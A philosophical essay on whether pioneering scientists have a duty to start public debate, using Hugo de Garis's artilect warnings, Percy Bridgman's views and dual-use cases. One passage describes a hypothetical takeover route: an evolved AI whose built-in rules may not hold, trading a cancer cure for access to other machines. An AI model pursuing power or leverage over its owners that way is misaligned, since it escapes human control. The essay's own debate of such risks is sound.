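# Do scientists who pioneer dangerous technologies have a duty to start public debate about them?

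## What a duty to start public debate would require

Hugo de Garis is an Australian computer scientist who spent the 1990s and 2000s building what he called artificial brains, large networks of artificial neurons that he evolved on special hardware. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he wrote that machines descended from such work might one day exterminate humanity, that he would continue the work anyway, and that the public should be able to choose whether to stop people like him before they got too far. Physicists and biologists have faced versions of the question this raises. Does a scientist whose work opens up a dangerous technology owe the public a debate about it, beyond what any decent person owes?

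De Garis describes himself as raising the alarm. This could mean telling people about a danger, getting them to debate it, or speaking privately to a government minister. A scientist could have a duty to do one of these but not the others.

### Five things a scientist might owe

- A duty to inform: tell the public what one's work may lead to, and leave it to others to take up the matter.
- A duty to start debate: try to make the public discuss whether and how to develop a technology.
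- A duty to stop: give up the work, or the dangerous part of it, because of where it may lead.
- A duty to warn only those who can act: take the danger to the people able to reduce it (a regulator, a funder, the few other laboratories in the field) and keep it from everybody else.
- A duty to leave the framing to others: let people outside the field decide which questions the debate is about, which options it includes and who gets a hearing.

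Suppose a microbiologist breeds a bacterium that digests PVC, the plastic used in drainpipes and much household wiring. It could clear landfill sites, but it could also strip the insulation from a city's cables if someone spread it deliberately or it escaped. She can do any one of the five things without doing the other four.

She can inform the public without trying to start a debate. She writes a plain newspaper account that asks whether cleaner landfill is worth the risk to wiring, answers the two readers who write in, and returns to her research. Anyone can now learn about the bacterium, but nobody discusses it, and she doesn't try to change that. Or she can try to start a debate while telling people very little. She tours town halls and lobbies for a parliamentary hearing on plastic-eating microbes in general, with her own list of questions, but never mentions that she already has one.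 She can destroy the cultures and move to unrelated research without telling anyone why, in which case the next laboratory to have the idea starts with no warning. She can telephone the electricity regulator and the three other groups working on the problem, ask them to keep quiet, and continue her work. Finally, if somebody else calls a public hearing because of a rumour, she can decline a seat on the committee that drafts its questions, volunteer nothing, and continue her experiments.

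A duty to leave the framing of the debate to others requires only restraint, so a scientist who never speaks in public fulfills it. It constrains her only if she wants a debate, because whoever starts a debate usually picks the question. De Garis, for example, asks his audiences to choose between building godlike machines and not building them. A scientist cannot both inform the public of a piece of news and warn only those who can act on it.

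The duty to start debate is also harder to fulfil than the duty to inform. A scientist has informed the public once she has put a clear and honest account where people will find it. A debate needs other people, and she can't be obliged to do what she can't do alone, so her duty can only be to try. One ignored article looks like too little effort and abandoning a career to campaign looks like too much, but the idea of a duty to try doesn't settle how much between the two is enough. One of de Garis's own early attempts gives some sense of scale. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in a magazine for AI researchers, de Garis (1989) pleaded for a world conference on the "artilect debate". "Artilect" is his word for a machine far more intelligent than humans.

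A debate about whether to develop a technology also has to start while people can still decide against it, and de Garis wanted the discussion to begin well before the machines were close. Scientists can find reasons to wait, though. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of machine-intelligence researchers in the 1970s, describes establishment figures who opened a discussion of their own social responsibility and ended up in favour of postponing action.

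Other writers propose less demanding duties. The philosopher Günter Abel (2020), in *Bounded Responsibility and Bounded Ethics of Science and Technology*, holds that scientists have an obligation to take part in public debates, while the decisions stay with politics. His examples are climate change and the coronavirus pandemic, which the public was already debating at length, and joining a debate is much easier than starting one. The bioethicist Frida Kuhlau, whose dissertation The Ethics Blog summarises, says researchers' responsibilities include considering the possible harms of their work, reporting activities of concern and occasionally limiting the spread of results. Researchers could do all of this without the public hearing about it.

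### Dual use

The PVC bacterium is dual use, meaning it can serve both good and harmful ends. In an older sense, the term refers to technology with both civilian and military uses. *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this older distinction as more strategic than moral. The two distinctions differ because a military use can be good, as when an army gives its soldiers a psychoactive drug to treat post-traumatic stress.

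In the moral sense kitchen knives are dual use too, so the property alone settles very little. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines something narrower, the dual-use problem. An agent has this problem when three conditions hold:

1. She is choosing whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create scientific knowledge or to spread it.
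2. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable ways and in morally undesirable ones.
3. The risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether she may go ahead.

Scientists, journal editors and policymakers can all face dual-use problems, and possibly so can whole governments or scientific communities. Thomas Douglas describes two obvious ways of dealing with such a problem. The person facing it can assess the likely uses and decide partly on that basis whether to proceed, or can change the circumstances to avoid the problem, for instance by finding a way to block the misuse. A microbiologist might breed a strain that dies outside landfill. A scientist can do either in private, so even someone who accepts that scientists must take dual-use problems seriously needs a further argument to show that they have a duty to start public debate.

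De Garis's case fits the usual definitions of dual-use research only loosely. In *Responsibilities or Requirements*, Jo Husbands (2014) describes such research as work that scientists do for beneficial purposes but that others could misuse to cause deliberate harm. De Garis mostly fears that brain building will succeed too well, even if nobody misuses it. Arguments that depend on a malicious user, such as those for keeping recipes from terrorists, therefore don't automatically apply to his case.

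The label "dual use" also does not imply that anyone has done wrong. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that people sometimes use the term to accuse researchers of recklessness, and that this tends to silence them, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to speak up.

### General duties, special duties and roles

A general duty binds everyone, while a special duty is an extra one that some people have because of what they did, what they know or the role they hold. The microbiologist might have a special duty because she bred the bacterium, the referee of her paper because they understand the bacterium about as well as she does, and the laboratory's safety officer because the post exists to deal with such hazards.

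Philosophers often classify duties by whom they are owed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines special obligations as those owed to only some people, such as friends, colleagues or people one has made a promise to, and contrasts them with natural duties, which are owed to all persons simply as persons. A pioneer's duty to start debate would have features of both, since only a few people would have it but they would owe it to everyone. *The Scope of the Objective Agent-Relative* adds a second test, whether the duty depends on a person's status or acts, and a pioneer's duty would be special by that test.

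Role responsibilities are those that come with a position. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Heather Douglas (2003) points out that roles usually add to what a person owes. A parent, for example, takes on duties to a child and keeps all existing ones. Occasionally a role removes a duty. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Douglas lists scientists' role responsibilities as reporting data honestly, sharing important results with each other, responding to valid criticism, reviewing colleagues' work and training the next generation. These all serve the search for reliable knowledge, and a scientist could meet every one without ever addressing the public.

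She derives the demand to think about consequences from the general duties not to be reckless or negligent, which she defines by drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one unknowingly but should have known better. If someone sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush, and the fire spreads, he is negligent if he never thought about controlling it and reckless if he knew the danger and didn't care. Scientists, she argues, have the same duty of care as car drivers, though they have more power to do harm and work in less familiar conditions. A general duty can therefore weigh more heavily on scientists than on others, so evidence that they bear a heavy responsibility does not by itself show that they bear a special one.

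People also disagree about how strict these responsibilities are. Husbands separates what scientists must do by law (requirements) from what they should do under professional norms (responsibilities). The duties at issue here are moral, whether or not any law backs them. Heather Douglas's later paper *The moral terrain of science* (2014) distinguishes a minimum demand from an ideal. If starting a public debate is an ideal, de Garis deserves some credit for trying and his silent colleagues did nothing wrong, but if it is a minimum demand, those colleagues failed in a duty.

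### Blame for the past and responsibility for what comes next

Abel distinguishes two meanings of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for the consequences of what one did or failed to do, and it leads to praise or blame. Forward-looking responsibility means having to help solve a problem. If the bacterium escapes, an inquiry may blame the microbiologist for a badly sealed flask, while the electricity company, which did nothing wrong, has to replace the cables.

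Heather Douglas treats some causal connection as necessary for blame but far from sufficient. The firm that sold the microbiologist her growth medium helped cause the escape, but nobody would hold it morally responsible just for that.

The point of a duty to start debate is to influence a decision that nobody has made yet, but the usual reason for giving that duty to pioneers is what they have already done. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, feels a "terrible burden of responsibility" because "I am part of the problem". It isn't obvious that helping to create a problem gives someone a duty to start debate about it, and somebody blameless may be better placed to do so.

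### Who counts as a pioneer

A pioneer is a scientist or engineer whose own work opens up a technology or makes it markedly more feasible. This definition is rather hard to apply. De Garis writes that he largely pioneered artificial brains, but his forecast of superhuman machines would be almost the same without his work. It rests on ever denser chips, quantum computers, molecular-scale tools for studying the brain and a neuroscience that did not exist yet, and nearly all of that was other people's work.

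One could turn this into a test by asking how much later the technology would arrive without a given person. If hundreds of people contribute, removing any one of them may cause hardly any delay, even though the technology would not arrive without the whole group. Scientists sometimes use this as an excuse, saying that somebody else will soon produce the same knowledge anyway. Thomas Douglas doubts that this is always true. Even where it is, he thinks a scientist may have reason not to join a group that collectively enables misuse, much as a consumer may have reason to care about her carbon footprint even if her own purchases make no significant difference to the climate.

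This leaves individuals with some responsibility, but as members of a group, so somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made bird flu transmissible by air between ferrets. Forty scientists signed the 2013 announcement that transmission studies would resume after a pause. The pioneers could be the two team leaders, the forty signatories, or everyone in both laboratories. Any cut-off will be partly arbitrary, and it may be better to treat pioneering as a matter of degree.

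Scientists can also be slow to realize that they are pioneering a dangerous technology. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), historians who studied reactions to the discovery of nuclear fission, set out to explain why it was such a surprise and why it prompted relatively little moral reflection in 1939. A duty to start debate early applies when scientists are least able to tell what their work could lead to.

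Some writers move the responsibility off individual scientists. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, argues that single scientists may have no guidance on how to rank their duties to knowledge and to society, and that research groups can reconcile those duties collectively. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* proposes dividing the work between scientists and other assessors who are less prone to bias. But how well a division of labour works depends on the duty. One scientist is enough to inform the public, and one stubborn scientist may be enough to start a debate, so her colleagues can leave it to her, but if each scientist leaves it to the rest, nobody does it. Stopping the research achieves little until nearly everyone able to do it stops. One person can deliver a private warning, but it stays private only if everyone else who knows keeps quiet.

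### The cases

Seven cases have shaped the views on these duties, or now put them to the test:

- 1939 to 1946: the atomic bomb, from the news of nuclear fission to the first arguments over controlling the weapon.
- 1973 to 1977: recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms.
- From 1989: artificial brains, and de Garis's warnings about artilects.
- 2011 to 2012: H5N1 influenza, and the experiments that made it spread by air between ferrets.
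- From 2015: genome editing, and the prospect of inheritable changes to human embryos.
- From 2023: public warnings by AI developers about the systems they build.
- From 2024: mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

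## Hugo de Garis's view that brain builders should warn the public and keep building

De Garis said he had a duty to start public debate about brain building, but not a duty to stop doing it. He defended this position in print from 1989 until at least 2008. In a long chapter of his 2001 book draft, he answers objections from people who wrote to him, and he concedes quite a lot in some of his answers.

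### What he built

De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics and worked in the computer industry until he was about 40, when he began a doctorate in AI in Brussels. For the doctorate he evolved neural networks, which are webs of simple units, or neurons, that pass signals to one another. The weight on each connection determines how strongly a signal gets through. His networks had 16 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others, so each network had 256 weights, which he wrote as a string of 2,048 ones and zeros.

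To get a network that could walk, he generated many random strings, built a network from each, and had it move a pair of stick legs on a computer screen. He kept the strings whose legs walked farthest and discarded the rest, then made new strings by copying the ones he kept with a few digits flipped or with sections swapped between two of them. Computer scientists call this a genetic algorithm. After enough rounds, the legs walked. He went on to evolve separate networks, called modules, for jobs such as turning or detecting a signal, and he thought a large enough collection of connected modules would deserve the name "artificial brain".

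De Garis's computer slowed down noticeably after about a dozen modules, so in Kyoto, from 1993, he worked on hardware that could evolve neural networks directly on reprogrammable chips. The engineer Michael Korkin built it. Their CAM-Brain Machine could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds and store 64,000 modules, which people would then have to connect by hand. In early 2001 four of these machines existed, but the modules still had to be connected, and de Garis had no artificial brain to show the journalists who were asking for one.

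Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later edited a journal issue on artificial brains with de Garis, admired the machine in his profile *Hugo de Garis*. But he pointed out that its users had to specify exactly which outputs a network should produce for which inputs. Much of what brains learn, such as how to deal with other people, doesn't come in that form.

De Garis took the work from Kyoto to Brussels and then to Utah, and by 2008 was directing the China-Brain Project in Xiamen. The project had 3 million yuan over four years to build a brain of 15,000 modules.

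### From a conference to a film

In the 1989 article, de Garis asked AI researchers for a world conference. In a companion paper for philosophers, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He wrote that very few of those physicists thought hard about life in a nuclear age straight after the news that the uranium atom could split. He added that people control an atomic bomb because it is stupid, but an artilect could redesign itself until nobody understood it. He discussed a ban or a moratorium (an agreed, temporary halt) but doubted that any authority able to enforce one worldwide would exist within 20 to 50 years. He asked for a new branch of applied moral philosophy to study the problem.

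For about ten years, de Garis set out the cases for and against artilects without taking a side. Friends told him it was hypocritical to expect humanity to choose when he wouldn't, so he took one. By 2001 he wanted a much larger audience because he thought that talking only to specialists would never start a great public debate. He planned to write a book that journalists would cover, and hoped Hollywood would then turn it into a blockbuster. He also spent about a year trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write on "artilect ethics".

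In his essay of February 2001, de Garis bet that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years. The finished book came out in 2005. In 2008, nineteen years after his first appeal, he appealed to philosophers again and conceded that they were largely unaware of the issue and that the debate was still mostly confined to technologists. He retired in 2010. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2012) reports in *Hugo de Garis on AI* that de Garis was by then advising on a Hollywood film and expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014.

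### The argument

In the 2001 draft, de Garis argues roughly as follows.

1. People who build artificial brains can see where the work is heading decades before the public can.
2. The decision whether to build artilects concerns everyone, because everyone would bear the risk.
3. An informed decision on something this complicated takes years of discussion.
4. For the next 30 to 40 years artificial brains will be useful, doing boring, dirty and dangerous jobs, and will not yet be a threat.
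5. Builders should therefore start the debate now, and they need not stop building now.

De Garis's view that brain builders may keep building depends on the forecast that useful machines will arrive decades before dangerous ones. His way to check this is the "climbing time", the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth in that intelligence. He thinks the public and governments would need 5 to 10 years to organise once they saw intelligent products in their homes. If the climbing time is longer than that, people can still decide after the evidence becomes obvious, but if it is only a few years, he says there will be no debate at all.

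He expected it to last for decades because brains are so hard to build. This is a guess about a technology that did not exist, and he is not very consistent about it. In one chapter he thinks researchers will need at least 50 years even to begin making real achievements in artificial brains, but in another he thinks it highly likely that artificial brains will be cleaning houses, babysitting and holding conversations within 20 years. If the second estimate is better, people have much less time to decide.

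The uncertainty does support warning early, in case the climb turns out to be short. But de Garis recognizes that a public that hears warnings for years without seeing any intelligent machines may decide the researchers are crying wolf. He proposes teaching people how exponential curves work, so that they expect a long flat stretch before the rise. That probably wouldn't help much, because people would see the same flat stretch if the warnings were wrong.

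De Garis also keeps going because he thinks stopping would achieve little. He believes that others will build an artificial brain if he doesn't, and that only an overwhelming public outcry, followed by something like a police state, could end the research. This is a familiar excuse, though he was one of relatively few people doing this particular work.

### Terran in public, Cosmist in private

De Garis expects humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects despite the risk, and Terrans, who want to prevent it. He disclosed his own position on both sides in a book for general readers: "So publicly I'm Terran. I'm trying to raise the alarm. Privately I'm Cosmist."

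In the essay of the same year, de Garis writes that the extinction of humanity would be a lesser tragedy, for him, than the artilects never coming into being. He is less sure in the book draft, where he asks himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that his work would cause billions of deaths. He answers that his cold, Cosmist side would push ahead, but that the idea is also totally repulsive to him and he will have to live with the dilemma.

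### The lecture votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that they would decide to wipe humanity out. The split was usually between 40/60 and 60/40, whereas he had expected about 10% to vote for building. He concluded that the issue divides people and that this division would make the coming conflict more bitter.

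The votes are weak evidence about what the public thinks. The voters had chosen to attend lectures on godlike machines, at least one of them at a university computer science department, and they voted just after the idea's main advocate had spent about an hour explaining it. De Garis gives no dates, audience sizes or vote counts.

The wording matters too. "Godlike" makes the machines sound magnificent, and voters had to guess whether "might" meant a risk of one in two or one in a million. They couldn't choose to wait, or to build machines only up to some limit. De Garis also noticed that most people, like him, were highly ambivalent, which a yes-or-no vote can't record. A roughly even split could come from people who are each torn or from two hostile camps, but only the hostile camps would give much reason to expect a war.

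De Garis had thought hard about the issue for years, yet the votes show that he underestimated his own audiences' support for building by 30 to 50 percentage points. That is some reason for experts to ask people what they think instead of assuming they know.

### Does building on undercut the warning?

People often accused de Garis of hypocrisy. He reprints one example from the *Crypt Newsletter*, whose writer called him a "technoquack" and noted that he was warning the world about robot brains he was inventing while also looking for a Hollywood agent. Goertzel makes the point more kindly by comparing him with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who also warned about technology while working on it. Their work on distributed computing and computer vision was only indirectly related to the AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering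 they warned about, while de Garis was working directly on what he warned about.

When a correspondent asks why he doesn't stop, de Garis answers that stopping would be logical for a Terran researcher, but he is a Cosmist. He wants artilects to exist, and he also wants the public to have a say in whether they are built. These wishes are compatible, just as someone can want a new motorway and still think the residents should vote on it.

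Continuing to build brains doesn't make de Garis's warning false, but it affects whether people believe it. He hoped that his credibility as a professional brain builder would help him raise the alarm. Some listeners will trust him because he knows the machines firsthand, but others will assume that anyone who truly expected billions of deaths would stop building them.

A more serious problem is that continuing to build undermines the choice he wants to protect. De Garis wants humanity to be able to stop the Cosmists before they get too far. He also predicts that brain-based products will become the world's largest industry, that rival armies will depend on them, and that the momentum will then be almost impossible to resist. That momentum would build during the decades when the technology is useful and he sees no need to stop. He was trying to add to it, and dreamed of national brain-building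 projects costing billions of dollars in America, Europe, Japan and China. By his own reasoning, the public would get to vote on artilects at about the time it could no longer enforce a vote against them. Researchers who refuse to continue at least avoid this problem.

De Garis probably contributed very little to this momentum. Four machines and a 3-million-yuan project did not create a world industry, so the objection applies much more to his policy as a rule for all brain builders than to anything he did.

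### Is he a suitable person to convene the debate?

De Garis disclosed that he is a Cosmist, so listeners can discount what he says in favour of artilects. The draft also has a chapter for each side.

Readers will find it harder to allow for de Garis's bias when he leaves warnings out. A former reporter who was friendly to his work wrote to him, suggesting that horror stories about robots might lead to a ban on de Garis's research. De Garis called this good advice and replied that he was pragmatic, like a reed that bends with the wind so that "my work continues". He said he would watch public opinion and perhaps tone down his warnings if it became too negative. His warnings are not much use to the public if he softens them when people start to act on them. This is the clearest sign that his stake in the work could distort the debate, and similar doubts arise about the AI company leaders who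 now warn about the systems they build.

De Garis's preference may also have affected which options he offered. In the 1990 paper, he accepts that engineers will build machines that are really intelligent and totally obedient, but sets them aside as not the issue. Another correspondent later proposed stopping just short of the artilect and building only machines without self-awareness. De Garis replied mainly that creating godlike creatures would be inspiring. That may sincerely explain why Cosmists would reject the compromise, but it doesn't explain to a Terran, or anyone undecided, what is wrong with it.

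He was also an experienced campaigner. In the 1980s he promoted what he called masculism, a movement against men supporting their wives financially, and got media coverage more than 150 times. He writes that this taught him he could promote a new ideology through the press, and that it helps explain what he is doing with cosmism. Elsewhere in the same draft he says his publicity is for the Terran side. He can't have been promoting both equally, and his stated ultimate goal was for at least part of humanity to become Cosmist and succeed.

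### The forecast of a war

De Garis predicted that the dispute would end in a war late in the 21st century that would kill billions of people, which he called "gigadeath". He got the number from a graph that plots about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and extends the curve to the end of the 21st century. He presents the result as the typical death toll of any major war at that date, though it rests on three data points, all from before 1946. The graph could at most show how deadly such a war would be, and it gives no reason to expect one over artilects.

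The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his wish for a debate, because public debate is one of the early steps towards the war he predicts. In the 2008 sequence of events, household robots get smarter, people start to argue about them, political parties form, saboteurs burn down robot factories, assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and finally the Terrans try to exterminate the Cosmists.

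De Garis considers the objection that raising the alarm might bring the war closer. He replies that the war isn't certain, and that humanity has a better chance of surviving a war among humans than an attack by artilects. But he puts the Terrans' chance of winning at 50-50 or a bit better, so humanity could easily fight the war and still end up with artilects.

It is difficult to say whether the forecast helped or harmed the discussion, because all the evidence is anecdotal. It probably helped get de Garis on television. He reports frequent coverage in the United States, Britain, France, Australia and Poland, and three of the messages he reprints mention CNN's coverage of him. But a literary agent told him the manuscript was "fantastical" and would be very hard to sell to publishers. Singer wrote back that he couldn't decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". A computer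 scientist asked Goertzel whether de Garis was truly insane.

The anecdotes don't show whether people were reacting to his forecast of war or to his claim that machines would be trillions of trillions of times smarter than humans. Goertzel finds the political predictions much less convincing than the science and expects any future world war to be about religion, money or national pride, but he praises de Garis for facing a question that most of his colleagues avoided. The forecast seems to have attracted journalists and put off some of the people who could have organised a serious debate.

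Other AI researchers worried that this kind of publicity would damage the whole field. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) and the committee of Britain's biggest AI society wrote that Kevin Warwick was distorting the image of AI. Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had been telling the press that robots would soon take over. Their complaint was about Warwick, but it would apply to de Garis too.

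### Critics of the danger itself

Brain builders have nothing to warn the public about if artilects pose no danger. Roboticist Chris Malcolm's *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000) collects arguments against the idea that superintelligent machines will replace humans as the dominant form of life. Malcolm thought the idea silly and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously.

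In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Blay Whitby (2000) argues that de Garis, Warwick and the roboticist Hans Moravec confuse what is possible with what is inevitable. He accepts that machines could in principle come to dominate humanity, but says greater intelligence wouldn't automatically give them power, since the most intelligent people don't generally rule human societies. Machines would also need a reason to want power, and Whitby suspects that these writers are projecting human motives onto them.

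De Garis answers much of this in his replies to correspondents in the 2001 draft. He thinks artilects might be as indifferent to people as people are to mosquitoes, and he doesn't claim that they will want to rule. Because engineers would have to evolve such complex machines instead of designing them, nobody could predict their behaviour or be sure that a built-in rule against harming humans would last. A clever machine could also trade for power, for example by offering its owners a cure for cancer in return for access to other machines.

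So the danger doesn't depend on machines having human ambitions. Whitby is still right to question inevitability, because de Garis moves from "nobody can be sure" to an almost certain war with little argument. But the case for a public debate requires only that war be possible, which Whitby grants.

Warwick agreed about the danger but drew a different conclusion. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* reports that he thought machine intelligence would soon outstrip humans and enslave them, and that their only hope was to become cyborgs, part human and part machine. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes how he experimented on himself in 2002, connecting the nerves of his forearm to a robotic hand 3,400 miles away that copied the movements of his own.

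De Garis thought Warwick's cyborg solution naive because it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. Someone with that much computing power in her head would be "an artilect in human disguise", and Terrans would fear her even more because they couldn't tell her from a human at a distance. He conceded that the distinction between cyborgs and artilects would be useful while the machines were still modest. With Warwick's proposal, there was an option besides building artilects or not building them, and by 2008 de Garis was listing Cyborgs as a third camp.

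### What became of his forecasts

De Garis announced in 1993 that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001, the CAM-Brain Machine could handle 75 million, which de Garis called "only one order of magnitude off". That is a fair description of the hardware's capacity, but he had not yet assembled the brain.

In February 2001 de Garis moved the date for the billion-neuron brain to about four years later. The project he was starting in 2008 was for 15,000 modules, fewer than a quarter of what the old machine could store. If each module had about 1,000 neurons, as before, the brain would have had around 15 million. He also expected people to be spending hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computers within 10 to 20 years, more than the world economy produces annually.

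De Garis forecast that storage would reach one bit of information per atom by about 2020. In 2017 IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom in the laboratory, at a temperature close to absolute zero. Hard drives on sale at the time used roughly 100,000 atoms per bit, and nothing like the apple-sized device he described, with a trillion trillion bits, existed in 2020.

AI did advance a great deal, but by other methods. Engineers trained very large networks on huge collections of text and images, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of examples. They did not evolve modules with genetic algorithms or wait for neuroscientists to explain the brain, as de Garis thought they would have to. His warning still stands, because he always said that others would build the machines if he didn't. But the way AI advanced weakens his claim that brain builders are in the best position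 to see what is coming. He promised to keep the public informed about progress in the laboratories, but his own laboratory was a poor place to follow that progress.

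## The view that scientists owe no more than other citizens

De Garis thought he owed the public a warning partly because he was building the machines himself. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman denied that scientists owe the public anything of this kind. Bridgman won the 1946 Nobel Prize for experiments at very high pressures and had taught Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime effort to design the atomic bomb. Many physicists felt guilty about the bomb. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) quotes Bridgman's response from a 1948 issue of *Time*: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

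### Bridgman's case

Bridgman set out his case in "Scientists and Social Responsibility", a 1946 talk that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in 1948. He rejected the idea that scientists have a moral obligation to make sure that society puts scientific discoveries to good use. He pointed out that such an obligation would give scientists a duty to control what happens to their discoveries. It would also give society a right to demand this of them and to punish them if they failed, and he objected above all to this right.

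This would be a very demanding duty. A physicist who tells everyone what nuclear fission can do would still fail at it if a government built bombs anyway. To fulfil a duty to start debate, she only has to try to get people talking, even if they then choose badly. So Bridgman was partly arguing against a claim de Garis never made.

Bridgman thought society should decide how discoveries are used. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) reported that he told a Harvard audience in October 1945 that responsibility for the bomb fell on "the government and people who called for its creation, not upon the scientist". Politicians already decide which research to fund and which industries to regulate, and he wanted them to use those powers. This is a good reason for scientists not to make the decision themselves, but not a good reason for them to keep quiet, because people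 can only decide about discoveries they have heard of. The American people could hardly have called for the atomic bomb, since they first learned of it on the day it destroyed Hiroshima.

Scientists may also be no better than anyone else at judging how a technology should be used. In his lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) complained that scientists sometimes use talk of responsibility as cover for intruding into subjects they know nothing about. Bronowski (1956), in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, held that the nation, not its scientists, should decide whether to invent something or disclose it, using the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In a 1957 issue of *Physics Today*, Allen Astin quoted a plea for scientists to pursue political aims as citizens, without trading on their scientific fame, and to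 remember that their moral judgments might be wrong. Astin still thought they had an important responsibility to inform the public about their work.

People can start a debate without being qualified to settle it, much as a nurse can report an unsafe ward without knowing how to run a hospital. A physicist who knows how to split an atom can raise the question of whether to bomb a city, even though that knowledge doesn't qualify the physicist to decide it.

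Bridgman cared most about freedom. He worked alone in his own laboratory and machine shop and, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him (2024), had no interest in building scientific empires. He thought this way of working was threatened by large government projects and by the growing demand that scientists take responsibility for the results of their work. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable".

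According to Jalloh, Heather Douglas rejects two arguments for the view that scientists owe no more than other citizens. The first is that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, and the second is that holding scientists morally responsible for their results would burden science so heavily that society would lose more than it gained. Douglas holds scientists to an ordinary duty of care. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and it would be strange to call that an unacceptable limit on their freedom.

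Jalloh defends a narrower version, that only the aim of understanding should count when a scientist judges a theory or an experiment. Similarly, someone playing chess to win shouldn't pick a move because it would teach his opponent something, though he can have other aims and obligations outside the game. This is a reasonable view of how to judge evidence, but it doesn't excuse a scientist from speaking in public, because that is a separate activity.

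Bridgman could reply that public debates endanger freedom by provoking bans, and he did worry about this. In March 1946 he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the planned nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, because he thought the argument that the bomb wouldn't make the ocean explode might be weak. An exploding ocean, he wrote, "would not very much affect a world of dead men". He was more concerned that, if the ocean didn't explode, the public might later learn that scientists had taken the chance without doing everything they could to rule out an explosion, and that the reaction might destroy science. On this reasoning, scientists who want to stay free have a selfish motive to look for possible disasters in advance and little to gain from hiding what they find.

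Leading physicists, including I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, commented on Bridgman's paper in the *Bulletin*. Some pointed out that scientists can consider the consequences of their work voluntarily, out of inner compulsion or as citizens. Bridgman himself acted this way. During the war he asked for more intensive work, and he later measured how uranium and plutonium behave under enormous pressure, which contributed to the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In the Harvard talk where he denied that scientists were responsible, he proposed handing the bomb to an international body with powers of inspection. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which urged peace because of the threat from hydrogen bombs.

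Bridgman's argument is mainly about compulsion. It may show that nobody has a right to punish a scientist who stays out of public life. But people have many duties that nobody may enforce, such as keeping a promise to a friend, so a scientist who stays silent may still be doing something wrong.

At times Bridgman came close to accepting a special duty himself. In a 1950 passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Percy W. Bridgman Quotes*, he wrote that having a social philosophy is even more important for a scientist than for the average man. He argued that scientists can appreciate some aspects of the relation between science and society better than anyone else, and that if they don't insist on these, no one else will. He was probably thinking of what science needs from society, but the same reasoning would apply to dangers that only scientists can see.

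Bridgman also lost some of his confidence in society's decisions. In *Some of the Broader Implications of Science* (1957), he conceded that nothing guarantees society will put inventions to good use, and complained that mass opinion, which he thought could not be the best-educated opinion, had taken control of American democracy. If he was right, letting an uninformed public decide how inventions are used is risky.

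### Uses that nobody can foresee

A scientist who can't tell what people will do with a discovery has nothing very definite to start a debate about. Oppenheimer relied on this uncertainty in his lecture, saying that no scientist can hope to evaluate what his research will eventually produce for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He wouldn't argue against scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work, but he thought this had been very ineffective and always would be. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity and vigour of his science. He also thought scientists, at least as a group, had a responsibility to communicate the truths they found, but he called it tragically naive to expect this to ensure that people used those truths well.

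The argument that scientists can't foresee how their work will be used is strongest for research at an early stage. Marie Curie reminded an audience at Vassar College that nobody knew radium would be useful in hospitals when it was discovered. The argument is much weaker for the physicists at Los Alamos, who knew what they were making. Bridgman thought the time between a discovery and its application was getting shorter, which would leave scientists with less to guess. People can also debate a possibility without an accurate forecast. De Garis got many of his dates and methods wrong, but his audiences could still discuss whether they wanted machines more intelligent than themselves.

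Some scientists accept that somebody must think about how science is used, but say it isn't their job. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin objected when *Time* put a story about cruise missiles in its science section. He said that the subject was technology and engineering, and that the use and misuse of knowledge was the realm of "politicians, engineers and technologists". Oppenheimer told a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who took a more extreme view. A colleague asked Hilbert to assure a group of engineers that science and technology were not hostile to each other. Hilbert told them that the two had nothing whatever to do with one another.

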